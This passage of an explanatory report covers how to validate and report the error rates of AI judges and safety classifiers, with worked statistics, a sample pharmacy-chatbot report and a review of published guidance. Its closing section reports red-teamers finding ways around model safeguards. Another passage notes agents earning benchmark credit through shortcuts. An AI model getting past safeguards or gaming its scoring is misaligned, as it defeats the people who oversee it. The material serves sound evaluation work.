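ΔJ can miss changes in sensitivity and specificity because it adds them together. If one rises as much as the other falls, ΔJ is zero. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 for both systems although their measured rates are 14 points apart. In a milder case from Fiedler's own results on engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was a clear 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, but its sensitivity was somewhat higher, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 21 points when the true lead was about one point. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer and takes no extra labels.

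The same problem can arise within a single chatbot's responses if the judge makes more errors on some subjects or on long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for such groups, correcting each group's rate, and combining the corrected rates. Each group needs its own validation sample, so this is practical only for a few large groups.

### If the human labels are wrong

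All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. On borderline cases, careful people often disagree, and the procedure may produce the wrong label.

Suppose the labellers recognise 90% of the responses that are harmful under an ideal reading of the policy and 98% of the harmless ones. If 8.75% of the 8,000 responses are harmful under that reading, the labellers would label 9.7% harmful. With a random validation sample, the correction recovers the 9.7%. This is a sound estimate of how these people would have labelled the full set, including their mistakes.

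Label errors distort the corrected rate much more when the validation sample is balanced. In a sample of 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts, the labellers would mark 20 of the harmful texts as harmless and four of the harmless ones as harmful. Their "harmless" group would then contain 196 harmless texts and 20 harmful ones. If the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs, it correctly flags 17 of those 20, but each counts as a false alarm. Its apparent specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.88 and its apparent sensitivity falls to 0.83, so the Rogan–Gladen correction turns the measured 12% into slightly less than zero.

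So Rogan–Gladen's main advantage, that it tolerates a different base rate, depends on nearly perfect labels. When the labels are only this good, a random sample from the test set is much safer than a balanced collection from elsewhere. An evaluator who has to use a balanced collection should have a second person check the texts where the judge and the labeller disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements would tend to make the judge look better than it is.

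*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, reduces its dependence on labels and on the judge by detecting violations mechanically where it can. It uses a judge only for some of the remaining runs. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only the mechanically detected violations, and an uncorrected rate, which adds the judge's flags. It reports the Rogan–Gladen figure separately to show how much the result depends on the judge's estimated errors.

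An evaluator can estimate how often a specified group of people, following a written policy, would label a response harmful, without knowing whether it truly is. Prediction-powered inference works with numerical labels as well as yes-or-no ones, so if 60 of 100 raters find a response harmful, the evaluator can label it 0.6 instead of taking a majority vote. The result is then an estimate of the average share of raters who find a response harmful. The evaluator can also bound the effect of label errors. If expert review would overturn at most 2% of the labels on a random sample, the rate under the experts' labels is within two percentage points of the rate under the original labels, before allowing for sampling error.

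Estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity is harder without trusted labels. Statisticians can estimate both from the pattern of agreement among three or more raters, but the usual methods assume that the raters' errors are unrelated. AI judges share many of their mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, and these methods would treat agreement on a wrong verdict as evidence that it was right.

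Better labels can't fix a poor choice of test prompts either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a study that measured how often attacks made chatbots break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. The study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even if its judge perfectly recognised when a chatbot had complied, most of the successes it counted would be answers that the policy may allow.

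## What should an evaluator report before a classifier is relied on?

An evaluator can certify only that one version of a judge, with one grading prompt and one policy, makes errors at stated rates on one population of texts, and that those rates are good enough for one use. If any of these changes, the figures may no longer hold. Error rates change with the prompt, the policy and the texts, so no evaluator can certify that a judge is accurate in general.

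A vendor's claim that a guard model is "95% accurate" leaves out nearly all of this. Someone who runs a forum for nurses can't tell from that figure whether the model classifies conversations about overdoses correctly, or whether the vendor's policy allows such conversations.

### The use determines the evidence

An evaluator can rank two chatbots without knowing the exact rate of harmful responses for either, but only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both. Checking this requires human labels for both chatbots, so, as Fiedler points out, sharing one set of error rates saves less labeling than evaluators hope. Once they have shown that a judge makes similar mistakes across a group of models, later evaluations of those models can share the labels.

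To estimate a harmful rate, the evaluator needs labelled texts from the population in question and a correction for the judge's errors.

Blocking messages live is more demanding than ranking chatbots, because each wrong verdict affects somebody. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages may still rank chatbots well, but as a live filter it would block 50,000 of every million harmless messages. The filter's owner needs to know its error rates at the threshold in use, its precision on real traffic, and how it performed when testers tried to get past it.

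OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) similarly distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models. OpenAI recommends that every evaluation report state which kind of claim it is meant to support. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each model, while a claim about safeguards requires testing them against the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount.

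### What to put in the report

The report should begin with the exact version of the judge and the full grading prompt, including the policy, any worked examples and the output format. Describing the prompt only as "a standard harm rubric" is not enough, since small changes in wording have moved measured rates by 20 points. The report should also name the company that runs the judge. *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (its old name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

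The evaluator should next report the settings, including temperature, reasoning effort, number of runs, voting rule and threshold, as well as the number of unreadable verdicts and how they were counted. Every answer the judge wrote is worth keeping, because another evaluator could then recount the results under a different rule, for example with "controversial" treated as harmless.

Readers need to know who labelled the validation sample, what instructions the labellers had, how closely they agreed before discussion and how they settled disputes. A judge's agreement with human labels means little if the labellers barely agreed with one another. UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to spell out what counts as a correct, partly correct and incorrect answer, because the level of detail affects how robust the grading is across different human and model graders.

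An evaluator should report sensitivity and specificity separately, with confidence intervals and the underlying counts, for each category of harm and for borderline cases. Readers can then recalculate the overall figures for their own mix of texts.

For a live filter, the evaluator should also report the precision expected at the service's base rate and the evidence for that base rate, because precision measured on a benchmark doesn't carry over to live traffic.

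To show how stable the results are, the evaluator should also report the noise floor, measured on the same kinds of text, and the range of results across several paraphrases of the grading prompt. The evaluator should write these paraphrases before seeing any results. The range is needed even if the evaluator also reports an average, because a developer who passes a safety standard on average may fail it with half of the prompts.

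The evaluator should then test the judge on styles, languages and chatbots that weren't used to develop it. These tests can be small if they are only meant to find large failures. With fifty harmful texts in a new language, the evaluator can't distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from 85%, but will usually detect a fall to 60%.

The evaluator should report calibration if anyone will use the judge's scores, for instance to adjust the threshold or send uncertain cases to human reviewers. If the judge only returns a label, the evaluator can leave calibration out. The report should also list the changes that would make its figures out of date.

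### No misses in 300

Suppose a judge catches all 300 harmful texts in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n texts is:

P(no misses) = (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching all 300 is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A judge with a higher miss rate would do this even less often, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The general shortcut, known as the rule of three, comes from setting the probability to 0.05:

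upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If a classifier misses none of the n texts it should flag, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. The limit is therefore about 3% for 100 texts and 0.1% for 3,000. With 300 texts, one miss raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%, two raise it to 2.1% and three to 2.6%. An evaluator who wants a limit of 1% and expects one miss needs about 475 texts.

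A judge with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the maximum allowed, would catch all 300 texts only 22% of the time. Even a judge with a miss rate of 0.1% would fail about one test in four. A developer who insists on a perfect score will therefore reject many judges that meet the standard, and may be tempted to keep testing until one passes. Doing so would invalidate the limit on the miss rate, as would correcting the judge after two misses and retesting it on the same 300 texts.

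The 300 texts also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 30 requests and makes ten variants of each, and the judge treats all the variants of a request alike, the test effectively contains 30 cases and the limit is about 10%.

The limit applies only to the population the texts came from. A perfect score on direct requests in English gives no limit for requests in Swahili or requests disguised as fiction. If the evaluator found the 300 texts by looking through another judge's flags, the limit covers only harm that the other judge could detect. A judge that flags everything would also get a perfect score, so the result is useful only alongside the judge's specificity.

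### A sample report

The numbers in this example are invented. A pharmacy chain's chatbot, A, answers customers' questions about medicines, and the chain is considering a judge that flags dangerous advice. Three pharmacists labelled 2,010 randomly chosen live replies and found ten harmful. Ten is too few to measure sensitivity, so the chain added 290 harmful replies that chatbot A gave to questions written for the test. A reply is "clear" if all three pharmacists chose the same label and "borderline" if they split two to one.

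| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Version 3.2, temperature 0, one run; full prompt and policy attached | |
| Unreadable verdicts | 11 of 2,300, counted as flags | |
| Pharmacists' agreement | Same label on 2,120 of 2,300; Fleiss' kappa 0.77 | |
| Live base rate | 10 of 2,010 (0.5%) | 0.3–0.9% |
| Sensitivity, clear cases | 216 of 220 (98%) | 95–99% |
| Sensitivity, borderline cases | 52 of 80 (65%) | 54–75% |
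| Specificity, clear cases | 1,890 of 1,900 (99.5%) | 99.0–99.7% |
| Specificity, borderline cases | 80 of 100 (80%) | 71–87% |
| Expected precision on live replies | 23% | 14–35%, from uncertainty in the base rate alone |
| Verdicts that differ between two identical runs | 18 of 180 borderline, 5 of 2,120 clear | |
| Measured rate on live replies | 1.9%; from 1.6% to 2.8% over five paraphrases fixed in advance | |
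| Sensitivity in Spanish | 33 of 50 (66%) | 52–78% |
| Specificity on chatbot B | 470 of 500 (94%) | 92–96% |
| Live replies scored 0.9 or higher | 80 of 200 harmful (40%) | 33–47% |

The report supports using the judge to select English replies from chatbot A for review. With 10,000 replies a day, the judge would flag about 194, of which 45 would be harmful, and miss about five harmful ones. A few pharmacists could check the flagged replies.

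Whether the chain should block flagged replies automatically depends on what the customer sees instead. It would be blocking 149 harmless replies a day to stop 45 harmful ones. That may be reasonable if the customer is invited to speak to a pharmacist, but it may not be if a question about a missed dose gets no answer.

The chain can report that between 0.3% and 0.9% of its live replies are harmful, but that estimate comes from the pharmacists. Correcting the judge's figure of 1.9% would give the same central estimate with a margin of error of at least 0.6 percentage points either way, so using the judge does not improve the estimate.

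The report doesn't support comparing chatbots A and B by their measured rates. If both really gave harmful advice in 0.5% of replies, and the judge's sensitivity were about 90% on each, the judge would flag 1.9% of A's replies and 6.4% of B's. The report also doesn't support using the judge in Spanish, where it may miss up to half of the harmful replies. The chain can't treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm either, because only 40% of replies with that score were harmful.

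Nearly all the harmful replies came from questions written for the test, while the harmless ones came from customers' questions. If real harmful advice is borderline more often than it was in the test, the judge will miss more than five harmful replies a day.

### When to test again

Whether retesting is needed depends on what has changed. Human labels describe the texts rather than the judge, so they often remain valid when the judge is updated.

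| Change | Human labels | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version, settings or grading prompt, with the same policy | Reuse | Run again |
| Policy | Relabel the texts that the change could affect | Run again |
| Chatbot, language or group of users | Label new texts | Run on the new texts |
| Base rate only | Label a fresh random sample | Reuse, and recalculate precision |

Each time someone revises the prompt after seeing its mistakes on a set of labeled texts, that set becomes a less reliable test of the next prompt, and eventually the evaluator needs a new set.

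Regrading the same texts every week can catch a vendor's unannounced update, but the owner needs to know how many verdicts normally change between runs. If the pharmacy chain regrades 500 texts and about 1% of verdicts normally change, it should expect around five changes. Twelve or more would happen by chance less than once in three years of weekly checks, so twelve is a sensible trigger for a full retest.

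A fixed set won't show when customers start asking different things, so the chain would also need to label a fresh sample of live replies now and then. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, cites drift and unforeseen outputs as a reason to monitor AI systems after release, and says validated methods for doing so are only beginning to appear.

### A grading prompt published in 2024

Readers can learn a lot from a published prompt and a full table of results, as an early government evaluation shows. In October 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. US AISI measured how helpful the model's answers to harmful requests became when testers used methods designed to get around its safeguards. A judge scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help), and US AISI published the entire grading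 prompt.

The prompt defines all five scores. It instructs the judge to grade an answer's content and ignore its tone, and it caps the score of any answer with large omissions. It also states that the request is probably harmful and that the judge's scoring will "play a critical role" in preventing such content. The experiments on stated stakes found that statements like these may shift a verdict, so an evaluator today would have good reason to remove them or test their effect.

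The institute's first judge, adapted from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, often gave perfect scores to answers that staff thought were not very helpful. Staff then scored 50 answers themselves and revised the judge until its scores came closer to theirs. The final judge matched the staff score exactly on 32 of the 50 answers and was within one point on 47.

US AISI and UK AISI published the full grid of scores, so readers can calculate more than the agreement rate. When the judge and the staff disagreed, the judge scored higher 14 times and lower four times. Across all 50 answers, the judge's average score was 3.36 and the staff's was 3.10. If we count a score of 4 or 5 as harmful, staff found 21 harmful answers. The judge flagged all 21, but it also flagged four of the other 29, a false positive rate of 14%, with an interval from about 4% to 32%. Catching 21 out of 21 is still consistent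 with a true miss rate of up to about 13%.

Even these figures probably overstate the judge's reliability, because staff had tuned it on the same 50 answers. They had also scored those answers by intuition, without a rubric, as the evaluation acknowledges. The judge was an unreleased version of the model under test, trained to be helpful without refusing so that it wouldn't decline to grade the worst answers. This worked, but it meant that outsiders couldn't rerun the grading and that the judge was grading a closely related model.

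US AISI and UK AISI warned against taking the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate for release.

### What current guidance asks about graders

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, from November 2026, gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. It says the basic question in such a test is whether the model did the right thing with a given input. A judge answers that question in most benchmarks, so the company's more specific advice on judges is also worth reading.

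Anthropic wrote *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme. It asks them to compare graders with expert labels and report the agreement, to consider using a different model from the ones being tested, and to read a sample of transcripts themselves. The common faults it lists include models that grade themselves or related models, rubrics that handle borderline cases poorly, and scores that shift with superficial changes to the prompt. It suggests at least 1,000 items for a test with single questions and 100 for one with complex conversations, but doesn't say how many human labels are needed to check the grader.

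OpenAI concentrates on AI agents, whose results depend heavily on the tools and budget they have. It asks evaluators to report details including the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget and the checks for distorted results. Some of those checks concern grading, such as whether the model earned credit through a shortcut or the scoring was unfair. In OpenAI's example, METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long half the time. Human reviewers found that some successes were shortcuts, and removing them cut the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI does not ask evaluators to measure a judge's error rates against human labels, though, and reviewing only apparent successes would miss correct work that a judge had rejected.

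The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most detailed advice on judges, in a guide mainly about testing what models can do. It says evaluators should validate judges against human judgments on a representative sample, check them for bias and calibration, and keep logs of their answers. It also suggests considering several judges or rubrics, and prediction-powered inference. The guide excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals, and tests of how models tend to behave, so many of the benchmarks that use safety judges fall outside its scope.

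The guide recommends using the same graders and rubrics for every model, so that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how they were judged. This is sensible but not sufficient, because the same grader can make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's.

| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement with expert labels; a different model as grader; reading transcripts | Number of human labels; separate rates for misses and false alarms |
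| OpenAI | Fixed scoring in comparisons; checks for shortcuts and unfair scoring | Error rates measured against human labels |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Validation on a representative sample; checks of bias and calibration; judge logs | Number of human labels; separate rates for misses and false alarms |

None of the three calls for reporting a judge's expected precision at the base rate of a live service, though that figure often determines whether a filter is usable.

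The international guide builds on a draft from NIST and refers readers to it for more on scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026. The draft offers voluntary practices, mainly for technical staff, for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST has since sought comments on two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift, or how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something, and is open for comment until February 2027.

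### Cost, secrecy and hindsight

A full report takes a lot of work. If three pharmacists each label 2,300 replies, they produce 6,900 labels, which takes 115 hours at one minute per label. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first.

Much of the list takes little work, however. Publishing the prompt, version and settings is easy, and repeated runs and paraphrases need computing time but no new labels. A few well-chosen labels can also prevent a bad mistake. In the sample report, 100 harmless replies from chatbot B would probably have been enough to show that the judge raised far more false alarms on B than on A. These steps are enough for someone who only wants to sort a reading list of conversations, but a company that blocks medical advice should do the rest of the list too.

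Owners of live filters have a better reason to withhold details, since publishing the prompt and threshold would help people evade the filter. For this reason, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some information about current protections, but staff, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company receive the full version. Outside evaluators can also check private details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish the results of its risk assessments.

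A company can similarly give an outside evaluator a filter's prompt, threshold and test texts, and publish the error rates for broad categories. This argument for secrecy is much weaker for a benchmark's judge, because no user is trying to get a message past it.

A developer who tests several graders and reports only the best result will overstate that grader's accuracy, even without intending to mislead. Suppose ten grading prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%, and an evaluator tests each on 100 labelled texts. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 90% by luck alone. Similarly, a developer who picks the prompt that classifies the fewest texts as harmful will understate the harm. Developers also have many designs to choose from. RAND, an American research organisation, tested five ways of building an automated grader, from a single rubric to software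 that optimises the prompt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using separate texts for tuning and for the final test. As a starting point, it suggests 70% to 80% of the texts for tuning and the rest for the final test. It also asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. For a judge with few harmful examples, it may be better to reserve more than 30% for the final test, because having fewer test texts widens the interval around the final result.

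A third party can also hold the test texts. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in 2026 NIST began a programme that withholds its test data from models before evaluating them, starting with models that handle images as well as text. A similar arrangement for judges would stop developers from tuning their judges on the test texts, though developers could still learn from repeated submissions if they saw a score each time.

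### Attackers who adapt

The most serious objection is that no test can certify a filter against people who change their behaviour in response to it. This is true of the error rates described so far. A miss rate of 1% describes texts drawn from some population, but an attacker looks for the texts that the filter misses. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse and share it, and the filter may miss nearly all the texts that use it.

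In an example from the OpenAI guidance, expert testers at UK AISI found a single method that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. A high detection rate on ordinary versions of those requests would not have revealed this weakness.

Testers can measure how much effort an attack takes and report who tried, what access and tools they had, how long they spent and how much they achieved. A finding such as "ten experts spent 400 hours and found no method that worked on more than a third of the requests" is useful to an owner who mainly worries about casual misuse, but it is little evidence that the classifier would withstand a government with a large team.

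Automation may make such tests stronger. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways past the company's classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's findings with the weaknesses that outsiders reported for payment in bug bounties between April and September 2026. It then said it had met its goal of at least matching what all the participants could find together. A different group of attackers could still find weaknesses that the system and those participants missed.

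Evidence about how much effort it takes to evade a classifier also goes out of date faster than an ordinary error rate, because methods spread and attackers' tools improve. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find more ways around Claude's safeguards than their testers had in a limited period, and suggested that monitoring after release could give more reliable evidence than pre-release testing. Evaluators should therefore retest a live filter when a new method of evasion is discovered, even if the judge, prompt and policy haven't changed.
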